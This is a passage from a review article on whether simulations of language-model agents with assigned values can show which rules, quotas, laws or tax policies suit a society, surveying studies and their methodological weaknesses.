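Gemini did best, with a top score of 0.82 in English and 0.70 in Japanese. The researchers abandoned a prompt if at least 10% of the answers in its first trial were invalid. For the ten basic values, GPT-4o passed with all eight versions of the prompt in English but only three in Japanese. Claude passed with two in English and one in Japanese. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that models learn from Japanese text to avoid blunt statements, but didn't test this.

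An agent can have a high control score and still be unrealistic. On this scale, Ana's benevolence rating of 5.5 becomes 0.9 and her average rating for the other values becomes 0.57, so her control score would be only 0.33. To score 1, an agent must completely reject every other value, including those that usually accompany the assigned one.

In the main experiment, the researchers paired agents running on Gemini in all 55 combinations of the ten values. Each pair had ten separate conversations about their hobbies and ten about what to prioritise in a house they would share. After ten turns of each conversation, each agent rated its trust in the other from 1 to 5.

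| Values of the two agents | House, English | Hobbies, English | House, Japanese | Hobbies, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4.52 | 3.70 | 4.15 | 3.87 |
| Same higher-order value | 3.97 | 3.15 | 3.97 | 3.74 |
| In between | 2.90 | 2.27 | 3.62 | 3.23 |
| Opposed | 2.06 | 1.70 | 3.43 | 3.39 |

In English, ratings of closeness, on a scale from 1 to 7, also fell as values diverged. In Japanese, the effect on trust was much smaller, and agents with opposed values who discussed hobbies trusted each other slightly more than agents whose values were neither similar nor opposed. Sakamoto and colleagues connect the higher and more uniform Japanese ratings with a cultural emphasis on harmony. The weaker control of values in Japanese may also explain them, since agents that express their differences less have less to disagree about.

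Identical pairs are also more alike than any two people, because both agents have the same backbone model and the same value prompt. They may trust each other partly because they write the same way. Pairing agents that share a value but run on different models would help separate the effect of the shared value from the effect of similar writing.

The ratings are also only statements of trust. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues note in *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* that little is known about how the trust that models express relates to implicit measures of trust. In the fishing village, a better test would be whether a villager lends its catch to a neighbour who might not repay it.

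Mixed values helped Huang's groups write rules but reduced trust between pairs here. Both effects could occur in one village, where members might think of better rules but be less confident that their neighbours will follow them.

### Why the effects may not carry over to people

Assigned values can change what a group of agents does. The evidence is strongest in CIVA, where communities faced the same conditions and a program counted the survivors. But none of the three studies compared its groups with human groups, and there are several reasons to expect that human groups would behave differently.

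The prompts produce far more extreme values than real people tend to hold. GPT-4o's benevolence rating of 1.21 out of 6 corresponds to a person who rejects nearly every statement about caring for others, and a CIVA community could consist entirely of such residents. A study with realistic profiles might find much smaller effects on the group, although Suchecki and Florès found that models can also exaggerate the influence of real people's values.

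Values also matter more than usual in CIVA's world, because its residents live close to starvation, can kill without punishment and forget a betrayal after three days. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to dangerous settings without institutions. In a town with police, where residents remembered betrayals for longer, selfish residents might behave much like benevolent ones.

People also combine values in ways these prompts don't capture. In the Israeli money game, cooperation was high only among players who rated benevolence high and power low. Each of CIVA's prompts targets one value, so its results can't show whether benevolence would still protect a community whose members also want power.

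Another reason is that agents and people can produce similar group results while behaving differently as individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Of the nine models tried, Llama 4 was chosen because its average cooperation was closest to people's. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated 37% of the time and the agents 29%. In both groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. But individual agents varied less than half as much as people did, and they responded differently to what their neighbours had just done.

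This matters because the effect of changing a few people's values depends on how everyone else responds. Suppose twenty villagers in both a real village and its simulation each take three fish a day, for a total of 60 in each village. Five then become benevolent and take only one each. If the other agents ignore the change, the simulated village takes 50 fish, more than the 40 the lake can replace in the harsh setting. If the other real villagers respond to their neighbours' restraint by each taking one fish less, their village's total falls to 35 and the fish stock survives.

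## What have simulations of rules, laws and policies shown?

To find out whether a norm suits people with particular values, a researcher has to vary the norms and the values in the same experiment. The smallest version needs four fishing villages. Agents who prize benevolence fill two of them and agents who prize power fill the other two, and one village of each kind has a quota. The lake, the backbone model and everything else stay the same. These are invented results, in days before the lake empties:

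| Villagers | No quota | Quota | Gain from the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Power-minded | 10 | 45 | 35 |

The quota helps the power-minded village by 25 days more than it helps the benevolent one. Measuring this difference, which statisticians call an interaction, requires a crossed design, which tests every norm system on every population. A researcher who tried the quota only on benevolent villagers might decide it wasn't worth enforcing.

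Nobody seems to have published this experiment with Schwartz's values. According to Ajmeri and colleagues, computational modelling of how values and norms fit together is largely unexplored. Zhang and colleagues gave the communities in CIVA different values but kept the rules of their world the same. Huang and colleagues had agents with diverse values propose rules, but the agents did not live under them. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), which simulates hunter-gatherers with assigned moral types, mentions that its platform could also be used to compare equal sharing with sharing by contribution.

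*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) had agents play Port of Mars, a game in which settlers pursue their own goals but must also maintain the equipment that keeps everyone alive. The experiment assigned players social value orientations, from selfish to prosocial, and combined the leader's orientation with three forms of leadership. A selfish player spent three blocks of time per round on maintenance, compared with seven for a strongly prosocial one. Selfish players also rejected more trades. However, the paper suggests that the models may have a prosocial tendency that the orientation prompts can't fully override.

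### Fishing villages that make their own rules

Gupta and colleagues came closest to the crossed design, because they varied both the villagers' starting outlooks and their ability to vote and watch their neighbours. Some of their villages of ten agents also mixed altruistic and selfish members. Each round, an agent chose how much effort to put into fishing. Its catch was proportional to that effort and to the number of fish in the lake, and its savings then changed as follows:

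new savings = old savings + catch − food − cost of punishing someone − penalty for being punished

Gupta and colleagues did not show the agents these formulas, because a model that sees a payoff table may recall the solution to a familiar game. They wanted the agents to work out from experience how much fishing was too much.

The comparison of voting and observation used three models. The figure for villages with both abilities can be calculated from the other three figures and the overall average of 21.

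| What villagers could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27 |
| Vote and see how neighbours were faring | 23 |
| See how neighbours were faring only | 18 |
| Neither | 16 |

Selfish villages that could only vote lasted 38 rounds. Each starting population had the same number of runs, so the altruistic and mixed villages that could only vote must have averaged about 22. Voting may therefore have helped selfish villages most, which would be the kind of interaction a crossed design can detect. But the published test compares selfish voting villages with all voting villages, not with selfish villages that couldn't vote, so it doesn't show how much of the 38 rounds was due to voting.

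In their main experiment, Gupta and colleagues ran seven models with both abilities switched on, ten times for each starting population. They then calculated how much of the variation in survival each factor explained.

| Source of variation | Harsh setting | Rich setting |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone model | 6% | 28% |
| Starting outlook | 2% | 2% |
| Combination of the two | 11% | 4% |

The remaining 81% and 66% came from differences between runs with identical settings. In the rich setting, the choice of model explained fourteen times as much as the villagers' outlook did. In the harsh setting, outlook had no reliable effect overall, but its effect differed between models. Altruistic villages lasted longer on Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, while most villages on smaller models collapsed early whatever their outlook.

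The rules villages adopted also differed by model. When fish were plentiful, DeepSeek-R1 villages adjusted their fishing targets quickly, cautiously raised them after round 40, and often reached the 50-round limit. GPT-4o villages kept nearly the same target throughout and lasted about 30 rounds.

Outlook may have had so little effect because Gupta and colleagues assigned it in a single sentence, as a starting belief about how to fish. Agents could revise that belief every round, so the experiment tests the influence of a first opinion more than a lasting value. The experimenters also controlled only whether villagers could make a rule, and the villagers decided its content by vote.

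The evidence linking the simulation to human behavior is indirect. In the version with simple rule-following agents, cooperation collapsed after the researchers switched off punishment at round 15, as it does in experiments with people. The researchers did not make this comparison for the language-model villages. All seven language models they used are also now much less capable than the best models.

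### Changing the institutions

Other studies have changed the rules more drastically. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the agents and payoffs in a simulated market fixed and varied only the rules of exchange. Changing the rules affected outcomes about as much as large differences between model families did. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (2026) organised teams of agents according to seven historical political systems. On one model, the best system beat the worst by more than 57 percentage points, but the ranking changed with the model and the task. If a rule works best in a simulated village on one model, there is therefore little reason to expect it to work best on another.

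Models can respond differently to even a simple sanction. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a design from human experiments in which players choose each round between a group that allows punishment and one that doesn't. In the first group, a player can spend one token to take three from another player. According to *PAVE* (2026), agents running on reasoning models chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents chose the group with punishment and cooperated.

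Two studies extended GovSim, the test in which groups share a renewable resource. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and Guzman Piedrahita, 2026) let agents elect leaders who campaigned on an agenda. Elected leadership raised welfare by 55% and survival time by 129% across several models. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents wrote laws as short programs. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and the winning laws applied automatically in later rounds. A law could limit catches, impose penalties or expel members.

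Self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when resources were plentiful, but this advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity. Agents wrote laws that would have saved the group by removing some members, then voted against those laws. Whether such a law passed depended on when the removal took effect and whether the ballot named the person to be removed. A version of the simulation that also varied the agents' assigned values could test whether power-minded voters pass expulsion laws that benevolent voters reject.

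A search for the best rules also depends on how the researcher scores a society. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses

stability = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × harm

with a minimum of 0. *Internal vs. External* (2026) applies this score to six agents who write and vote on their own constitution, and to six who live under one that a search program wrote in advance. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminates the agent that contributes least. At most two agents can survive the 40 turns, so survival adds no more than 0.1 to the score, while productivity can add 0.5. Survival therefore counts for much less in this game than its weight of 0.3 suggests.

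### A parliament of damaged characters

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 agents detailed personas and changed the institutions around them. Each persona had core beliefs, such as "Power is the only currency that matters", along with a trauma, a hidden agenda and a point at which the character would abandon its principles. The society had ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. Over ten legislative sessions, it faced a 40% budget shortfall and a water shortage.

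Two electoral systems, two charters and two forms of debate make eight possible settings. The researchers report results for three, all with first-past-the-post elections.

| Charter and debate | Power-seeking | Citizen welfare | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | −0.21 | 2 |
| Charter of principles, free debate | 0.92 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Charter of principles, mediated debate | 0.45 | 0.18 | 9 |

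The charter's effect is hard to interpret because the researchers gave it to the legislators and the executive in their prompts, with instructions to put public welfare first and include minorities. It therefore worked partly as a value prompt. The power-seeking score adds to the difficulty because a program calculates it by searching speeches, bills and media reports for self-serving language, which agents told to serve the public will naturally use less.

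The mediator's effect is easier to interpret because both groups in that comparison had the same charter. But the agents' language may have improved more than their conduct, and Srinivasan and Patapati ran each setting only a few times. They also didn't repeat the experiment with a different set of personas, so it covers only one row of the crossed design.

### Law in Silico: crime and labour law

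*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated crime with real statistics. It used 10,000 agents for each of four unnamed countries, two developed (A and B) and two developing (C and D). Each agent had an age, gender, education, religion, income, and history of drug use and gang involvement. A program drew these traits in sequence so that income, for example, depended on education. The agents had no assigned values.

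Each agent then faced a tempting or provoking situation, such as a bar fight or a chance to steal from a luxury shop, and chose between two legal actions and one crime. The table compares the share of agents who chose the crime with the number of recorded crimes per hundred inhabitants.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, recorded | 1.35 | 1.57 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Theft, Qwen2.5-72B | 1.16 | 1.79 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
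| Theft, Llama 3.3 70B | 1.03 | 1.59 | 0.10 | 2.41 |
| Assault, recorded | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Assault, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 2.17 |
| Assault, Llama 3.3 70B | 11.99 | 7.13 | 36.24 | 41.00 |

Qwen's figures were very close in the first three countries. Llama produced 46 times too many assaults in Country A and thousands of times too many in Country C. Wang and colleagues attribute the high figures for developing countries mainly to unreported crime. That may explain some of the gap, but not Llama's error in Country A.

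The two quantities also measure different things. A crime rate depends on how often people get into bar fights as well as on what they do in them, but the simulation put every agent in a bar fight. A milder provocation would presumably have lowered the simulated rate without any change in the country. Qwen's close match may therefore be partly due to the choice of scenario. The differences between groups are better evidence. Agents who were young, male or poor, or who had gang ties, committed more crimes, which matches real patterns.

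Wang and colleagues next told the agents how severe the punishment was likely to be, on six levels. Crime rose sharply when agents read that people rarely get into trouble. From level 3 on, "serious consequences likely", no agent committed any of the three crimes. People do commit crimes that carry serious penalties, so these agents are much too easy to deter. In a simulated fishing village with agents like these, almost any quota backed by a heavy fine would appear to work perfectly.

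A second experiment modelled how laws are made. A company and three workers with different personalities, all running on DeepSeek-Chat, each acted twice a month for four months. The company could cut wages or safety spending, and the workers could sue, strike or sabotage equipment. One language model worked out the consequences of each action. Others acted as courts and legislature, which reviewed the lawsuits at intervals and wrote new laws where the existing ones left a gap. The courts could punish only what a law prohibited.

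| Legal setting | Workers' welfare |
|---|---|
| No law | 58.8 |
| Starts with no law, then legislates | 67.5 |
| Starts with basic labour law | 74.7 |
| Basic labour law, but suing costs money and counts as absence | 69.6 |

Welfare combines cash, working hours, hourly wage and the company's spending on safety. Each setting had six runs. If the spreads that Wang and colleagues report describe variation between runs, the gain from legislating is about 1.6 standard errors and the loss from costly lawsuits is about one, so either could be due to chance.

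The logs show that, without law, the company tried eight times to divide the workers by offering some of them bonuses, and in seven of those cases fewer than two workers kept protesting. With law, the company moved to a new form of exploitation each time the legislature closed a loophole. In another setting, corruption overturned 70% of the rulings and laws that favoured workers. The company then filed 4.3 lawsuits per run instead of 0.8, while the workers filed 3.7 instead of 7. The corruption was part of the design, but nobody had told the company to use the courts as a weapon. A simulation that limited agents to a fixed list of actions would probably have missed this response.

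The results again depend on the backbone model. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025) tested vaccination policies on agents with demographic profiles. Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 passed its checks for consistent behaviour, but Haiku and Phi did not.

### A tax with a calculable best answer

If a researcher tells villagers to value power, no formula gives the best quota for them, so there is nothing to check the simulation's answer against. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, got around this by giving agents explicit utility functions. Their 100 workers, running on Llama-3.1-8B, had skills drawn from American income data and chose how many hours to work. A worker's utility was

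u = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − ψ × l^δ

where c is income after tax and l is hours worked. The constant η sets how quickly extra money loses its value, and ψ and δ set how unpleasant extra work is. In a second version, workers also had personas with opinions about tax, such as an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. A worker dissatisfied with the tax system lost utility, and a mismatch of one tax bracket was enough to halve it. These opinions work somewhat like assigned values, though they concern only tax.

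Another language model, the planner, proposed a tax schedule each year, saw the results and tried again. The government returned all revenue to the workers in equal shares. Karten and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the best tax on an extra dollar of income:

tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight society gives to an extra dollar for people above that income. The number a describes how quickly incomes become rarer the higher they are, and e is how strongly income responds to tax. If G is 0.5, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. If e doubles to 0.5, the best rate falls to 33%.

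In the version with opinions and the seven American tax brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher on social welfare than actual US rates, and the Saez schedule scored 114% higher. The researchers produced this Saez schedule by making small changes to the planner's own schedule and keeping the best result, not by solving the Saez formula, so it could hardly have scored lower than the planner's. They could apply the formula properly only in a simpler version with three brackets and no opinions, and the Saez schedule scored higher than the planner's there too. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the planner as improving on Saez. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a different language-model planner outperformed a Saez schedule, so the ranking may depend on how researchers build the benchmark.

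The gains of 93% and 114% are in social welfare, calculated by adding up each worker's utility divided by their pre-tax income. This gives poorer workers more weight, but the total can also rise when a worker becomes worse off, so the gains don't mean that people were twice as well off. For example, if a worker cuts their hours and their income falls from 50 to 30 and their utility from 100 to 90, their contribution to social welfare rises from 2 to 3.

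The experiment also shows how long workers need to adjust to a rule before a researcher can evaluate it. When the planner changed taxes every 8 steps, workers had no time to adjust, and welfare reached only 62% of the best level found. With 128 steps between changes, it reached 90%, and longer intervals brought no further gain. A researcher testing quotas should likewise let the villagers adjust to each quota before comparing the results.

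Karten and colleagues then let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and held their utility at about 8,000, while the third had roughly a quarter less. This exploitation is easy to measure because the workers have explicit utilities. However, the study doesn't show whether they respond to a tax change as people would, since the researchers matched incomes to census data but never compared the workers' responses with real ones.

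### Predicting who gains from AI policy

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested agents against policies that governments had actually considered. Their dataset, PolicyCast, contains 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Each agent represents an organisation, such as NVIDIA, or a role, such as chipmaker. The agents' positions come from public records, including votes, regulatory filings and lobbying disclosures, rather than from assigned values.

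For each policy, a model receives its text, earlier events and profiles compiled from records that predate the decision. The model predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect, and whether each affected party will gain or lose. For predictions about who is affected and how, the examples and training data come from policies before 2024, and the test uses later ones. Official records show whether a bill passed. Most judgements about gains and losses come from researchers or expert analyses, so they are informed opinions rather than measured effects.

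Le and colleagues compared one prompt that covered all 34 stakeholder roles with a separate agent for each role. They scored the predictions of gains and losses on a scale where a perfect score is 1 and always guessing the more common answer scores 0.39.

The single prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than the separate agents with all three models tested. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own changed the scores by at most 0.02. GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 0.77. Its training data end in 2021, so it is unlikely to have memorized the outcomes. Richer profiles sometimes lowered scores. Adding descriptions of each party's activities and interests lowered DeepSeek-V3's score from 0.61 to 0.45, while adding sixteen past cases with known answers raised it to 0.72.

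Predictions of whether a bill would pass were less impressive. A rule based only on whether the bill was a US federal one scored 0.86, while a model given the bill's text scored 0.80. Adding earlier events raised the model's score to 0.89, but some of those events may have included later information. In a check of 50 policies, 229 of the events the researchers kept cited analyses published after the bill.

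The agents' conversations also made persuasion look more effective than it was. Le and colleagues took 121 proposals that agents had accepted and replayed each decision from the same starting point. Agents took the proposed action 6% of the time without the proposal, 36% with the other party's full pitch, and 40% when the prompt merely listed the action as an option. Alliances were similarly sensitive to wording. In a scenario about semiconductor export controls, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese parties. When agents were instructed to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions included both.

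Villagers at the lake might likewise adopt a quota after a moving speech only because the speech mentioned it. An experimenter can check by rerunning the simulation with the quota listed neutrally among the options.

| Study | Values assigned? | Norms varied? | Outcome scored | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Altruistic or selfish starting outlook | Ability to vote and to observe neighbours | Rounds survived | Known findings, for rule-following agents only |
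| Srinivasan and Patapati | Personas with core beliefs | Charter and form of debate | Power-seeking language, welfare, policies enacted | None |
| Wang and colleagues, crime | No | Expected punishment | Share choosing a crime | Recorded crime in four countries |
| Wang and colleagues, labour | Personalities only | Laws, corruption, cost of suing | Workers' welfare | Realistic starting wages and living costs |
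| Karten and colleagues | Utility functions, some with opinions on tax | Tax schedule | Weighted utility | US incomes, but not responses to tax |
| Le and colleagues | No, positions come from public records | Real policies | Passage, parties affected, gain or loss | Official records and expert judgements |
| Zhang and colleagues | Schwartz's values | No | Population over time | None |

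## Can such a simulation tell a good norm system from a bad one?

A researcher who recommends a quota to a real village because it saved the simulated lake relies on five assumptions. The recommendation can fail if any of them is wrong.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the lake | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The profiles represent the real population | Too few agents value both power and benevolence | A values survey of the villagers, including the spread and combinations of scores |
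| The agents act on their profiles | Agents told to value power still take two fish | Differences in catch between profiles that match those among people |
| The environment contains the incentives that matter | Real fishers can sell an illegal catch in the next harbour | Local records of prices, costs and enforcement |
| The agents respond to the norm as people do | A fine deters every agent but only some fishers | Human outcomes with and without a similar norm |
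| The outcome measure reflects the values at stake | The score counts fish and ignores hungry families | A decision by the people affected about what to measure |

Survey data can do much to meet the first assumption. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of support for phasing out combustion-engine cars. Each of its 514 agents has 57 attributes of one real survey respondent, including income, political views and experience with fuels. Such a population starts with a realistic mix of people, but the agents may still change their minds in ways that people would not.

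If the norm is meant for AI systems, the agents have to resemble those systems rather than people. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) lists properties on which the two could be compared, including the agents' individual goals, freedom to act and numbers.

### How the worse norm can win

The choice between two norms depends on the difference between their results, and a plausible-looking simulation can get the sign of that difference wrong. For example, suppose a village is considering fines for overfishing. Half the villagers cooperate even without fines. The other half free-ride, benefiting from their neighbours' restraint without showing any, but a fine would make 90% of these free-riders comply. The village's score is the share of people who cooperate, minus 0.30 for enforcement if there are fines.

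In the simulated village, the backbone model has a habit of being helpful, so half the agents who should free-ride cooperate by default.

| | Real village | Simulated village |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riders when there are no fines | 50% | 25% |
| Score without fines | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Cooperation with fines | 95% | 97.5% |
| Score with fines, after costs | 0.65 | 0.675 |

Fines are the better choice in the real village, but having no fines does better in the simulation. Repeating the simulation would not correct this, because the agents are too cooperative in every run.

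A little algebra shows when this happens. If f is the share of free-riders, s the share of them who comply when fined, and c the cost of enforcement, then

gain from fines = s × f − c

When s is 0.9 and c is 0.30, fines are worth having if free-riders make up more than a third of the village. The real share is a half and the simulated share is a quarter, so fines are worth having in the real village but not in the simulated one. If fewer than a third of the simulated free-riders had cooperated by default, the simulation would have ranked the norm systems correctly.

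The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If real fines made only half the free-riders comply, the gain would be 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, and the village would do better without fines. Simulated agents that are too easy to deter, like those in the crime simulation by Wang and colleagues, would make the fines look worthwhile.

For any two norms A and B,

simulated gap = true gap + (error for A − error for B)

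An error that affects both norms equally therefore cancels out. If the simulation had overstated the score by 0.25 both with and without fines, the results would have been 0.90 and 0.75, in the right order. In the example, the errors were 0.025 and 0.25, so they differed by more than the true gap of 0.15. If a researcher knows only that each score is accurate to within some margin, the ranking is safe when the gap is more than twice that margin.

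The effect of an error in the agents' behaviour also depends on how enforcement costs are structured. If enforcement costs 0.60 per free-rider instead of a fixed 0.30 for the village, the gain from fines is f × (0.9 − 0.6). This is positive for any number of free-riders, so the same error cannot reverse the ranking. Researchers can often work out in advance which errors would change their conclusion, and measure the relevant behaviour in people first.

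Some researchers propose using language models only to rank interventions, because the models tend to exaggerate effect sizes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* argues that such a ranking is less precise than it looks, and that only comparisons with human data can show how much less. For instance, a simulation of ten quotas might reliably separate the promising ones from the poor ones without showing which is best.

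### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Researchers seldom have human data on a norm's effect, so they usually check whether simulated answers resemble human answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check is useful. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of eleven messages about climate change or no message. They then had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku simulate the participants one by one.

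The models' predictions of individual answers were off by an average of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same as those of two simple regressions (23 to 24 points). But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions. The regressions had the advantage of learning from human data in both comparisons. Across countries, accuracy in predicting answers had almost no relation to accuracy in estimating effects (a correlation of 0.10).

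Li and Ji found that choosing a prompt for its realism made estimates of a message's effects less accurate. They compared the realism of prompts using people who had received no message, as a researcher would have to do before trying a new policy. The most realistic prompt, which showed the model answers from similar respondents, increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of what people would do, the error rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which asked the model to reason from a theory of values and norms, reduced the error in eight of nine cases, but it did not consistently do better on the test of realism.

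One problem was that the models linked belief and action too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was only 0.11 among people, but in GPT-4o-mini's answers it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. Reversing a message's argument generally moved simulated attitudes in the expected direction but had no consistent effect on simulated actions. These models are small and old, but they did worst at simulating actions, and a quota's success depends on how people act.

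### The PIMMUR principles

An experiment can also produce a false effect if its instructions reveal the expected result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets out six conditions for simulations meant to reveal something about human groups, and reviews 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. Thirteen of the studies concerned social norms, compliance and sanctions. Among studies that reported enough to judge, the table gives the share that met each condition.

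| Principle | What it requires | All studies | Norms and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality, values or role | 85% | 91% |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to summaries written by the researcher | 93% | 75% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 84% | 56% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 47% | 50% |
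| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 38% | 50% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on comparisons with human data | 36% | 8% |

At least 91% of the studies broke one or more of the principles, and 14 studies (2.4%) met all six. The norm studies scored low for realism because only about one in twelve compared its results with human data. Most of the others compared their results with a theoretical model or made no comparison. A theory may be wrong about people, so agreement with it is weak evidence.

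The researchers tested whether models could tell what a study was about by giving six recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the instructions from each study. The models identified the purpose 65% of the time. Older models had done so 51% of the time in an earlier check of 39 papers, so better models may make this problem worse. The fishing village is especially likely to be affected, because only about one in ten studies of public goods and shared resources kept its purpose hidden. An agent that recognises the tragedy of the commons may take two fish because it already knows the lesson about overusing a shared resource.

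Assigning values is compatible with minimal control if the researcher wants to know how people with those values behave, but telling agents how to act on those values is not. The prompt "You value power" leaves the agent to decide how many fish to take. Adding "so take as many as you can" puts the result into the prompt. The selfish outlook in the fishing simulations by Gupta and colleagues (catch as much as possible) comes close to this. However, the audit may be too harsh on studies like these, since the language models that judged minimal control often objected to personality traits that human judges accepted.

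The researchers also reran five published experiments after removing the flaws they had found:

- **Fake news.** The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that line, the share who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.
- **Friends and enemies.** The original agents saw everyone's relationships listed and sorted themselves into the patterns that a well-known theory predicts in 61% of cases. When they had to infer relationships from conversation, the figure was 34%.
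- **Rumours.** The original agents had orders to pass on a message as accurately as possible. Without them, its meaning decayed faster.
- **Following the crowd.** The odds that an agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high when it read a count of other agents' choices as when it heard their views in a discussion.
- **Growth of a social network.** A few agents still attracted most of the friendships, so this result held up.

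In the second experiment, the researchers added each correction separately. Hiding the purpose lowered the share of theory-like patterns by 26 percentage points, and giving the agents varied profiles lowered it by 14. Interaction alone had almost no effect. In the original version, agents cited the theory in their reasoning.

The researchers chose the five experiments from those that broke the rules on control or awareness, so the sample is not random. The effects mostly shrank instead of disappearing, but a smaller effect can still change which norm looks better. If an instruction to respect the community's rules accounts for half of a quota's effect, the remaining half may not outweigh the quota's drawbacks.

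### Are language models the wrong tool?

Fixing the instructions would not make a uniform population diverse. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* attributes the lack of variety to training. A language model learns to predict likely text, so it favours common views over rare ones, and its agents resemble an "average persona". In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers (33, 50 and 66) but gave far fewer of the answers in between.

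The paper suggests that researchers limit their claims according to how closely the agents match people. If the agents' behaviour matches people's on average but varies too little, a simulation may support a qualitative claim about a group, such as that cooperation declines over time. It gives weaker support for claims about exact proportions, and weaker still for claims about what happens to any one agent. If the average is wrong too, the simulation may be useless for learning about people. Of 21 prominent studies the paper reviewed, 14 compared their results with human evidence. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation.

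In the example above, whether fines work better than no fines depends on whether free-riders make up more or less than a third of the village. Even this seemingly qualitative comparison therefore needs the kind of accuracy that the paper describes as doubtful. A norm that takes almost no resources to enforce would be easier to judge.

The number of free-riders may also depend on the backbone model. The paper contrasts one study, in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 kept cooperating with partners who betrayed them up to 30% of the time, with another in which models never forgave a betrayal. Llama 3 was more exploitative than Llama 2. These models are all old, but the contrast shows how changing the model could move a simulated village across the threshold.

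Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, make a different objection: realistic conversation gets in the way of understanding. They start from the Bass model, a standard account of how an innovation spreads. If F is the share of people who have already adopted it, then

share adopting in the next step = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

where p is the influence of advertising and q the influence of other people. With p at 0.01, q at 0.15 and a fifth of a village already using a new kind of net, 3.2% of the villagers adopt it next. A researcher can change q and see exactly what follows.

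Zeng and colleagues then imagine building the same model with 100 language-model agents. Each step represents a year, but a conversation takes minutes, so one chat has to stand for a year of influence. The researcher has to keep the agents from making small talk and choose how a conversation leads to a decision. A fixed rule would make the conversation pointless, but if the language model decides, the decision is hard to explain. The agents must also stay in character for decades and yet change their minds when real people would. By the end, the researcher has thousands of pages of dialogue and no number like q to adjust. Zeng and colleagues call this an uncanny valley because the agents are too detailed to help explain a mechanism and too artificial to pass for people.

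They rate language-model agents weak for explaining social outcomes, mixed for prediction, and strong for helping a group of people learn together. For example, a fishing council could use simulated villagers to rehearse the arguments over a quota.

The objection is weaker against the simulated lake than against the objectors' own example. Each day at the lake is one step, which suits a short conversation, and a researcher can change the fine and rerun the village without understanding every message. The objection is stronger when the researcher wants to know why the fine worked, which is often necessary to judge whether it would work elsewhere.

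Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, reply that such problems can be solved. They group the problems into five challenges: too little diversity, bias against particular groups, answers shaped to please the user, human-like results from inhuman mechanisms, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They suggest remedies for each that most studies had not tried. For instance, researchers could base agents on long interviews with real people instead of a few demographic facts, or ask a model to predict people's behavior as an expert would instead of playing a person. Agents built from interviews with 1,052 Americans predicted those people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

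Their most relevant evidence comes from 70 survey experiments in the United States. GPT-4's predictions had a 91% correlation with the actual effects, after allowing for measurement error, compared with 84% for ordinary people's predictions. This comparison tests whether the model can predict effects, which it may fail to do even if its answers are realistic.

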